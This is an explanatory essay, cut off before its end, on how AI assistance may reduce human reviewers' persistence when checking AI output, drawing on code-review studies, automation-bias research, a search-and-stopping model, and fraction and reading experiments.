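# Short AI assistance and the erosion of human persistence in oversight work

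## What reviewers are asked to do, and what persistence means

Much of the work of supervising AI systems is reading their output and deciding whether to accept it. Reviewers often have AI help with the reading. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such help can leave people less willing to keep looking. This would matter a good deal to anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard, though how much depends on what the reviewer has to do.

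In one programming task, an AI coding agent wrote a function that merges overlapping class bookings in the same room. The code reads well and passes the automated checks, but one comparison uses "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than", so a class that ends at ten and another that starts at ten become a single booking. A reviewer who tries two back-to-back classes will see the fault, but one who only reruns the example supplied with the task may never find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 12 people who knew at least basic Python, and told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. One of the 12 caught the fault, and the group's average confidence that the finished code met the requirements was 4.08 out of 5.

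A silent defect is an error like this, which passes the visible checks and is found only by deliberate inspection or testing. This one was also a seeded error, a mistake that researchers plant in the material to measure whether reviewers find it. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. It was 8% on the booking task and 39% across all six tasks in the study.

Coding agents produce silent defects without anyone planting them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts an agent's patch (its proposed code change) as a solution if it passes the benchmark's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests that rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. That figure probably overstates the share of wrong patches, since stricter tests can also reject valid alternatives, as *Patch correctness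 in automated program repair* (2026) points out. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 32 of the 55 patches they classed as wrong had failed a test for behaviour that the original request may not have required. Still, passing the benchmark's tests is weaker evidence that a patch is correct than it seems, and passing the agent's own tests is weaker still. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which agents build software in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

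### Why the hard cases matter most

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must check or approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. (Some writers also apply the term "human in the loop" to people who label training data.) The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to defer to the system, and override it.

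Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, means methods that let people supervise AI when its work is too hard, or there is too much of it, for them to judge unaided. These methods usually give people AI help. In the booking case, a second AI system might list suspected faults in the patch, and the human reviewer would judge the list.

Either way, the human reviewer adds little on most patches. Correct patches would have been fine without review, and the tests already flag the ones that fail. The reviewer can add more on wrong patches that look right, and AI help catches only some of these. Shen and colleagues had three AI models review patches to Django, a widely used web framework, and every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. They also count about one in six passing Django patches as wrong. At those rates, about 167 of every 1,000 passing patches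 would be wrong, and the best AI reviewer would accept roughly 75 of them. Both numbers are uncertain because of the disputed labels, but a human reviewing those 75 would be reading code that had already passed the tests and a review by another AI.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human approval of agent-written code has become a rubber stamp because real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that people step in only when a reviewing agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. This would shorten the queue, but people would review only hard cases and would never see the errors that the reviewing agent confidently accepts.

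### Persistence, and what it is not

Persistence is the willingness to keep working on a hard case when free to stop. Researchers measure it by the time people spend before stopping, or by the skip rate, the share of problems participants choose not to answer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants had a skip button and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so a skip was a decision not to try. Approval work rarely has a skip button. A reviewer who wants to stop can simply approve, and the record looks the same as if they had checked everything.

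A persistent reviewer can still miss a defect for lack of skill. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated beginners caught 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. In five of 71 attempts, the participant produced output that exposed the fault but did not recognise what it meant. It is not clear that more patience would have helped. Participants did spend longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for those they missed), but some of that time must have gone on repairs. Tasks that took longer did not always have higher catch rates. The task with the shortest average time, 6.14 minutes, had the highest catch rate, 75%, while the booking task took 8.67 minutes. Time spent is therefore a fair measure of persistence only when people face the same case.

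A lapse of attention differs from giving up on a problem, because it can happen without any decision to stop. In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Low trust does not guarantee effort either. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

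### Four older terms, and a unit of measurement

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been right. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking the system's work at first, deciding it was doing a good job, and then leaving it to work on its own. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link complacency to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

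Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. The students in Skitka's study got six wrong directives from an automated aid and followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. Skitka also counts missing an event as automation bias, while other researchers would call it complacency.

Over-reliance is doing worse with AI help than without it on the cases where the AI is wrong, so showing it requires a comparison with unaided work. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison. On brain scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings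 both with and without the AI. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This drop is larger, but it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done with no advice.

People can also over-rely on an aid and still perform better overall than people without one. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68.

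Skill decay is the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the ability to notice what a draft has left out. A trainee who has only ever reviewed such drafts never developed that ability, which is a different problem with different remedies.

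Many of the experiments on these effects report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost their AI help skipped 20% of the test problems on average, compared with 11% in the comparison group. The pooled standard deviation was about 33 percentage points, so the effect size d is 9 / 33, or 0.27. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, but these labels don't distinguish between everybody skipping slightly more and a few people skipping nearly everything while the rest carry on as before. An organisation with a queue of approvals would want to know which had happened.

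### Bainbridge's argument

This concern predates AI assistants by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong.

The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, an arbitrary collection that tends to include the difficult ones. The easy work that kept the operator in practice is gone. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after a long spell of only watching may control it like a novice, overshooting the target and making the process oscillate around it. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Yet the operator usually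 has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than average.

The half-hour limit on attention is not the only problem with monitoring. If the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

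Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, saying that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and critical cases that most need a person. The part about lost practice carries over to code review more easily than the part about sudden takeover, because a plant operator may have seconds to act and a reviewer can usually take another ten minutes. Bainbridge remarks that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, but the extra ten minutes help only if the reviewer chooses to spend them. The 1983 paper deals with skill, knowledge and attention far more than with the willingness to go on.

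### Four claims that need separate evidence

Recent writing on oversight often combines several separate claims. The World Economic Forum article treats the pilots who followed faulty prompts, the lawyer who is out of practice, and the error that eventually goes unnoticed as parts of one process. They may be, but each claim could be true even if the next one is false.

One claim is that people gather less information themselves when an AI answer is shown, an effect called effort crowd-out. To test it, researchers need to record how much information people look at on the same cases with and without the answer on the screen.

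Another possibility is that effort stays low after the AI is taken away. A change in effort or performance that lasts in this way is called a carry-over effect. Researchers can test for it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, then removing the AI and giving everyone the same problems, with the freedom to stop.

The claim that skill declines is harder to establish, because a lower score may only mean that people tried less. A good study would take people who already had the ability, follow them for long enough, and give them a strong reason to try at each test.

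A further claim is that reviewers miss more errors because their persistence has eroded. Direct evidence would come from comparing the share of known errors that assisted and unassisted reviewers catch in the same material. Even a clear difference wouldn't establish the cause, since reviewers might miss errors through misplaced trust in the AI while their skill and persistence remain intact. Lower effort also doesn't have to mean a lower catch rate. An AI that points to the right line of code can save a reviewer most of the search and still raise the number of errors found.

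A study's design also limits which jobs its results apply to. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning and then tested people alone. A code reviewer normally keeps the assistant all day, so evidence on effort and catch rates with the AI present applies more directly to that job. Carry-over from earlier AI use matters more when the tool is down, or when the rules require the reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. A patch on which the AI reviewer has reported no problems is an intermediate case. The help is still on the screen, but the human reviewer has to find any fault alone and may well take the lack of comment to mean there is none.

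## How a reviewer decides when to stop checking

A reviewer can never be certain that a patch that has passed its tests is free of faults. The longer they look without finding one, the more confident they grow, and at some point they stop. A simple model of this search shows how a reviewer's beliefs, skill and persistence together determine the catch rate. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented, but psychologists have studied something close to each of its parts.

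### Checking as a search

Suppose a patch contains at most one error. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the chance of an error, as the reviewer sees it before starting.
- r is the rate per minute at which the reviewer would find an error that exists.
- B is the value to the reviewer of finding it.
- c is the felt cost of a minute of checking, in the same units as B.

If a reviewer finds an existing error at a constant rate of r per minute, the chance that it is still unfound after t minutes is e^(−rt). At r = 0.2, that chance is 82% after one minute and 37% after five.

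Finding nothing is itself evidence. A reviewer can reach minute t empty-handed either because the patch is clean, which has probability 1 − p, or because it has an error they haven't found yet, which has probability p·e^(−rt). The reviewer's belief that there is an error is the second probability as a share of the two together:

q(t) = p·e^(−rt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−rt))

One more minute turns up an error with a probability of about r·q, so it is worth about r·q·B, and it costs c. The reviewer should therefore stop when

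q = c/(rB)

The reviewer doesn't need to plan beyond the next moment. The reviewer's belief q can only fall while the search finds nothing, so if checking isn't worthwhile now, it won't become worthwhile later.

Writing odds(x) for x/(1 − x), the formula for q(t) simplifies to odds(q) = odds(p)·e^(−rt). At the stopping point, e^(−rt) is the share of errors still unfound, which gives

catch rate = 1 − odds(c/(rB)) / odds(p)

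A reviewer whose p is already at or below c/(rB) never starts checking. The formula also holds for a reviewer who is wrong about p, because p affects the catch rate only by determining how long they check.

Engineers have used models like this for factory inspection. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives the inspection speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people did an inspection task that involved both searching and deciding. They adjusted their decisions to the probabilities and costs, as an optimal inspector would, but they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan. A code reviewer who reads every patch exactly once would be following a similar rule.

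### A worked example

If r = 0.2, B = 100 and c = 1, finding an error is worth 100 minutes of checking, and the reviewer stops when q reaches 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5%. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer is right about p.

| Reviewer | Stops after | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.20 | 7.8 minutes | 79% | 42 |
| p = 0.10 | 3.7 minutes | 53% | 47 |
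| p = 0.05 | no checking | 0% | 50 |
| p = 0.20, c doubled | 4.1 minutes | 56% | 89 |
| p = 0.20, r halved | 8.1 minutes | 56% | 89 |

Across the first three rows, the AI's error rate falls by three quarters, yet slightly more errors get through. This reviewer always searches until the remaining risk is 5%, so a better AI saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the approved work. Further improvements reduce the number of missed errors only once p drops below 5%.

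An AI reviewer placed ahead of the human has a similar effect. On the Django figures from Shen and colleagues, the best AI reviewer would cut the number of wrong patches per 1,000 from 167 to about 75. If the AI rejected no correct patches and the remaining errors were no harder to find, the human in the model would still miss 44 errors, but would search for 2.7 minutes instead of 6.7. The remaining errors are probably harder to find, though. If they took twice as long to find and the human knew it, checking would no longer be worth starting, and all 75 would go through.

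The last two rows compare lost will with lost skill. Doubling how burdensome each minute of checking feels lowers the catch rate by exactly as much as halving the rate at which the reviewer finds errors. An organisation that counted only missed errors could not tell which had happened, but a reviewer who has lost will stops after about four minutes, while one who has lost skill continues for about eight.

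Time on task is a limited diagnostic. If r fell to a quarter of its original value, the reviewer would see no point in starting, so a severe loss of skill would look like a loss of will. The model also implies that a given reviewer spends less time on errors they catch than on errors they miss, because finding an error ends the search. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the opposite, but their times included repairs.

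### Why a minute of checking has a cost

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that demanding tasks require mental mechanisms that can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. On their account, the feeling of effort is how people experience weighing a task's benefits against what they give up to do it, and this feeling pushes them to put less into the task. Their account is an alternative to the explanation that mental fatigue occurs because effort uses up a physical resource.

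If that is right, c depends partly on what else the reviewer could be doing. The same patch would be more tiring to read with forty other approvals waiting. It might also be more tiring for someone used to an assistant that answers in seconds. This is close to one of the two explanations Liu and colleagues offer for their results. The other is that people who rarely work alone lose track of what they can do.

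*When do we experience effort?*, a philosophical paper, says there are two decisive objections to accounts that treat effort as a signal of cost. The stopping model doesn't depend on such an account. It assumes only that people behave as though minutes of hard thinking were costly, and they do. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much people discounted a sum of money when earning it took mental effort. The discount depended on how demanding the task was and on the person's age and general inclination to think. Two equally skilled reviewers may therefore have quite different values of c.

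A more general theory covers all four quantities. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, set out to explain what one region of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, contributes to decisions about effort. They call the mental setting that keeps a person on a task a control signal. It has an identity (which task) and an intensity (how hard to work at it), and its expected value is

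EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state is the person's current situation, including how hard the task is and how motivated they are. The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A signal's cost rises with its intensity. According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest expected value. The stopping rule is a special case in which the signal is "check for another minute", the outcome that matters is finding an error, and the expected value is r·q·B − c. The reviewer stops when this value reaches zero.

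Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the theory by varying the reward for good performance and how much the reward depended on performance. People put in more effort when the reward was larger and when effort made more difference to getting it. These two factors correspond roughly to B and r in the stopping model. A reviewer who doubts that looking harder would find anything has a reason to stop even when the stakes are high.

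The kind of stake matters too, and a single number B can't represent it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* summarises research that found people tend to work faster when good performance earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brings a penalty.

In the larger theory, people can also choose how hard to look, a choice the stopping model leaves out. A reviewer who skims uses less effort and finds less per minute but may spend as long on the patch as a careful colleague, in which case time on task would not show the difference.

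### What happens when errors are rare

The evidence on p comes mainly from visual search, where people look for a target in a picture that may not contain one. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of displays did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

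Much professional screening involves rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and that the image stays on the screen until the expert decides to move on. The searcher therefore decides when to stop, as in code review. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. In a baggage-screening game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

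The stopping model predicts all this for a low p, but early stopping may not be the main reason. People searching for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual interpretation, which is that people both give up sooner and require more evidence before they call something a target. A code reviewer who required more evidence might look straight at a suspicious line and not flag it, which the stopping model doesn't account for.

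Making people take longer did not solve the problem when Wolfe and colleagues tried it, which suggests that early stopping is only part of the cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven changes they tested, including forced slower responses and a second searcher on the same display. Detection of rare targets improved only when people were given bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. The result fits the idea that beliefs about p matter, but it suggests that they affect how people look as well as how long. A later study of moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attributes the misses to how strongly an item must stand out before it gets attention, not to early quitting.

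A more recent rival explanation is that people searching for rare things get bored and think about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the target's frequency added little to their predictions of who would miss it, though they think rarity probably still has some effect of its own. They measured mind wandering but did not control it, so the experiment can't fully separate cause from consequence. People in the rare-target group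 were also quicker to answer that there was no target, as early stopping would predict.

Mind-wandering makes it harder to tell lost will from lost skill. Participants whose minds had wandered took longer to decide correctly that a display had no target. A distracted reviewer might therefore spend a long time on a patch and still miss the error, and a manager looking at the timings would conclude that the reviewer needed training.

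Higher stakes help people find rare targets, but apparently not enough to make up for the rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed across targets than when they were equal. But when reward favored one target and frequency favored another, frequency had the stronger effect. That result must depend partly on the size of the rewards. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* suggests that people are also more likely to miss hazards when they are rare, even if the hazards are very dangerous.

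Most of these laboratory searches last seconds, and the searcher knows what the target looks like. A code reviewer may spend ten minutes looking for a fault without knowing what it looks like. Rarity probably weakens the search in both cases, but the laboratory percentages can't be applied to code review.

### When stopping early is a mistake

Stopping early is sometimes right. The reviewer in the worked example spends about 117 hours on 1,000 patches when p is 0.20, and none when p is 0.05. If p is in fact 0.05 and B reflects the harm an error does, those hours are better spent elsewhere, even though 50 errors go through. A low catch rate is evidence of poor reviewing only if one of the quantities behind it is wrong.

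The reviewer may be wrong about p. Someone who believes that 5% of patches are faulty when 20% are will check nothing and miss 200 errors per 1,000 patches. With an accurate belief, they would miss only 42. This mistake is easy to make because reviewers learn about p largely from the errors they find, and silent defects that they miss leave no trace. Suppose the reviewer starts with the correct figure of 20% but then updates their estimate of p to the share of patches in which they found an error. In the model, their estimate drifts down to about 13% and their catch rate settles at 64%. If c is doubled, they find errors in 11% of patches in the first round and 2% in the second, and then stop checking. After that they find nothing, so their estimate of p falls to zero and they have no reason to start checking again.

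The reviewer may also overestimate what a minute of their time is worth, which makes c too high. A high c serves the organisation well if the reviewer would otherwise spend the time on another important case. But if they would otherwise answer email, or if checking just feels slow compared with asking an assistant, they will miss errors that were worth the time to find.

Finally, the reviewer may value finding an error less than the organisation does. Suppose p is 0.05 and finding an error is worth 1,000 to the organisation but only 100 to the reviewer, whose manager mostly notices how quickly the queue moves. The organisation would want the reviewer to spend 11.7 minutes checking each patch, which would catch 90% of the errors. The reviewer, with the same skill and an accurate view of the AI, has no reason to check at all.

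## What ten minutes of AI help does to persistence afterwards

If AI help makes unaided checking feel slower or more tiring, a reviewer will stop sooner even when their skill is intact. The most direct evidence for this comes from three experiments by Liu and colleagues. They recruited 1,222 people online, gave roughly half of them an AI assistant for about ten minutes, took it away, and counted how often people in both groups gave up on the next three problems. People who had lost the AI gave up more often in all three experiments, but the difference was small, and in the largest experiment it could easily have been due to chance.

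### The three experiments

In the first experiment, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems for a flat fee of $2.60. The first 12 problems grew harder, from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. The control group worked alone, while the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. Both groups then did the same three test problems unaided. The sidebar disappeared without an announcement at that point, but the opening instructions had told the AI group that ChatGPT wouldn't be available for some problems. Everyone could skip any problem and knew that their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

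This experiment had a selection problem. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own. At the control group's exclusion rate, the AI group would have lost about 42 more people. If those 42 skipped half of their test problems, which is plausible for people who struggle with fractions, they would account for the whole difference in skipping.

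The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. That rule and the attention check removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, which disappeared before the test, as the AI did. On the same test problems as before, the control group solved 4 percentage points more than the first experiment's control group, and the AI group solved 14 points more than the first AI group, as one would expect if weak participants had lowered the first AI group's score.

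The third experiment replaced fractions with reading. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts with opposing views on a topic, such as whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and chose the best of four answers to a question about each pair. They answered five questions with or without the AI, then three more without it. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could read the texts that fast.

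| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Test problems solved (AI, control) | Test problems skipped (AI, control) | Cohen's d for skipping (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 185, 122 | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) |
| 2, fractions | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| 3, reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The difference in solve rates was statistically significant in all three experiments. The difference in skip rates was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.239), which was the largest of the three and the better of the two that used fractions.

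### How large the effect is, and who gave up

Liu and colleagues don't combine their experiments, so the pooled estimates here are calculated from their published figures. Weighting each effect on skipping by its precision gives a pooled d of about 0.19 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.31), or 0.17 (0.02 to 0.31) without the first experiment. Both estimates assume that the true effect is the same for fractions and for reading. Allowing it to vary between experiments raises the estimate to 0.22 and widens the interval to 0.05 to 0.39. So there is probably an effect on skipping, and it is small by the usual labels.

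Each person had three test problems and could only skip none, one, two or all of them, so the published standard deviations give a rough idea of how the extra skipping was spread across people. In the first experiment, the figures imply that about a quarter of the AI group skipped at least one problem, compared with about one in seven of the control group. Around half of the people who skipped any, in both groups, skipped all three. Most people who lost the AI therefore attempted every problem, and a minority gave up almost completely. If reviewers behaved the same way, a few people would approve nearly everything with little scrutiny, and an organisation would have to look at individuals to find them.

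The reading result depends on very few skips. The control group skipped two or three problems out of 249, and the AI group about 20 out of 255. To check whether dropout had distorted the result, the researchers removed the two people in the AI group with the lowest test scores, which reduced that group's skip rate from 8% to 6%. The difference between the groups remained significant (p = 0.019), but removing two people shrank it by more than a quarter, so its size can't be estimated precisely.

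Skipping explains only part of the fall in solve rates. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the gap between the groups consists of extra skips and extra wrong answers. In the first experiment, extra skips made up 9 points of the 16-point gap and extra wrong answers made up 7. The split was 3 and 3 in the second experiment, and 7 and 6 in the third. People who had lost the AI were less accurate even on the problems they attempted. Their extra skipping might have been expected to raise that accuracy, since people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

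### People who asked for answers did worst

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. The people who asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, which is close to the control group's 77% and 7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this mix of uses may be why the overall difference in skipping was not significant.

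People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is not randomised. The groups had similar scores and skip rates on the three problems they did beforehand, but those were one-step problems and can't show who would stick with a harder one. The people who never used the AI solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, which hadn't used AI either. Whatever led them to ignore the assistant presumably also made them better at the test. Similarly, some of the people who asked for answers would probably have done badly anyway.

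An experiment that changes how people use the assistant avoids this difficulty. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some users of a fractions assistant feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed over. These users asked for complete answers less often and did better on a later test without the AI. Asking for answers therefore probably causes some of the harm, at least to test scores. The study did not measure persistence, so it does not show whether the feedback improved that too.

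### A close repeat of the fractions experiment

Maier and colleagues also come closest to a replication. They used the fractions task from Liu and colleagues, preregistered their predictions, and ran the experiment online in August 2026 with 704 people in the United Kingdom. Participants did ten practice problems and then six test problems alone. One group of 137 had an ordinary assistant during practice, and a control group of 146 had none.

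The AI group solved 62% of the test problems and the control group 65%, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group, which no longer had the AI during the test, also reported working slightly harder on it than the control group (7.77 and 7.57 on a nine-point scale), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped trying.

Maier and colleagues did not find the effect, but their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The difference works out to a d of about 0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.32. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues found a d of 0.19 for the fall in solve rates, which is well within that interval. Maier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a d of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

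The assistant in the later study also behaved differently, giving guidance by default and the full solution only when someone explicitly asked. Fewer than 40% of the people who had this assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and Maier and colleagues think this may be why they saw so little harm. Another possible reason is that the researchers told participants beforehand that the test would measure what they could do without the AI, which gave them a reason to practise.

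Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues found in 2024 that AI improved people's performance on a task involving a series of decisions, with no detectable loss of skill when they later worked without it.

### Other reasons people might skip

The control group had more practice. In the first experiment, its members had worked through 12 problems by hand, while many people in the AI group had only read answers. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem, so someone who had already worked it out had less reason to skip it. Practice is a less convincing explanation of the reading result. People may get used to a type of question after five examples, but they don't become much better readers in ten minutes, and the effect on skipping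 was largest in the reading experiment.

Lack of practice also matters because people skip problems they can't do. The extra wrong answers suggest that this was happening, though people who try less hard also make more mistakes. Skip rates alone can't distinguish a loss of motivation from a lack of skill, but the time people spent before giving up would help, as in the stopping model.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the second and third experiments, the researchers told the control group to take their time working through the solutions and recommended pen and paper for fractions. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI however they liked and didn't mention taking time. The extra advice could plausibly have reduced skipping in the control group by a few percentage points. The first experiment didn't have this flaw, but it had the selection problem.

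Another possibility is that any easy stretch of work would have had the same effect. When the test began, the control group had just done the hardest practice problems by hand, and two of the three test problems were no harder than those. The same problems must have felt like a sudden increase in effort to people who had been reading answers for ten minutes. An extra control group could test this by doing ten minutes of trivially easy fractions without AI before the same test. If its members skipped as often as the AI group, the cause would be the contrast in effort, and AI would be just one way of producing it. The practical consequences might not differ much, since AI makes a great deal of work easy.

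People may also have been annoyed at losing a helpful tool. flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* goes further, comparing the assistant to a vending machine for answers. It argues that the experiments show what happens when a perfectly reliable reward stops, and that they tell us nothing about lost capacity. The control group also lost a sidebar before the test, but this only partly answers the objection. That sidebar contained only worked examples people had already seen, or general reading tips, so nobody would have missed it much.

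The blog post also objects that assistants in everyday use don't come with an answer key. That hardly matters for fractions, which current models get right without one, but it matters more for code review, where an assistant is often wrong and users learn to expect that. The post is right, though, that the study's design can't distinguish a brief reaction to losing the assistant from a lasting change in habits. A brief reaction should fade within a few problems, or at least by the next morning, while a change in habits should persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, on three problems, and say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

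### Whether pay would remove the effect

Participants in these experiments received a flat fee and faced no penalty for skipping, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly lost nothing by giving up. Two studies that paid for good performance found no drop in accuracy or scores after people lost their AI help.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. People earned a small bonus for each correct solution. In the middle part of the experiment, some could pay a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal the position of one object. In the last part, when no one had AI, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The group that had had the cheapest AI help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had any. They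 may have been slower because they had learned less, but they did not rush through the puzzles.

But the AI help in this experiment was much weaker than a sidebar full of solutions. Each request revealed one of six positions and cost money. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, used a more work-like task and higher stakes. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem from several sources and write a reply to their boss. Participants could earn up to about $18, roughly 15 times the hourly minimum wage. After submitting the reply, they answered questions about the case without AI. People who had an AI assistant during the task did no worse on these questions than people without one. Among less-educated participants, those who had the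 assistant did slightly better than those who didn't, by 0.17 standard deviations.

This is encouraging, but the follow-up questions were about a problem that people had just solved, often with the AI's diagnosis fresh in their minds, whereas Liu and colleagues gave people new problems. How people used the AI again seemed to matter. Among those who relied on it heavily for the reply, those who spent more time on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up than those who spent less. As with the people who asked for hints about fractions, the participants chose how much time to spend, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the people themselves.

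Neither study gave people a way to skip, and both differ from the fractions experiment in many other ways, so pay may not explain the different results. A cleaner test would repeat the fractions experiment and pay half of the participants for correct answers. Even if the extra skipping disappeared in that half, the original finding would still be relevant to some review work. A reviewer who gets the same salary whether or not they look closely, and whose approvals nobody checks, is much like a participant on a flat fee.

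### Why AI help might make people give up

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that getting answers in seconds leads people to expect problems to take less time, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to improvements and stop noticing them. The effect could reinforce itself, because each answer from the AI would make the next unaided problem feel longer and the next request more tempting. In the stopping model, this would make each minute of work feel more burdensome.

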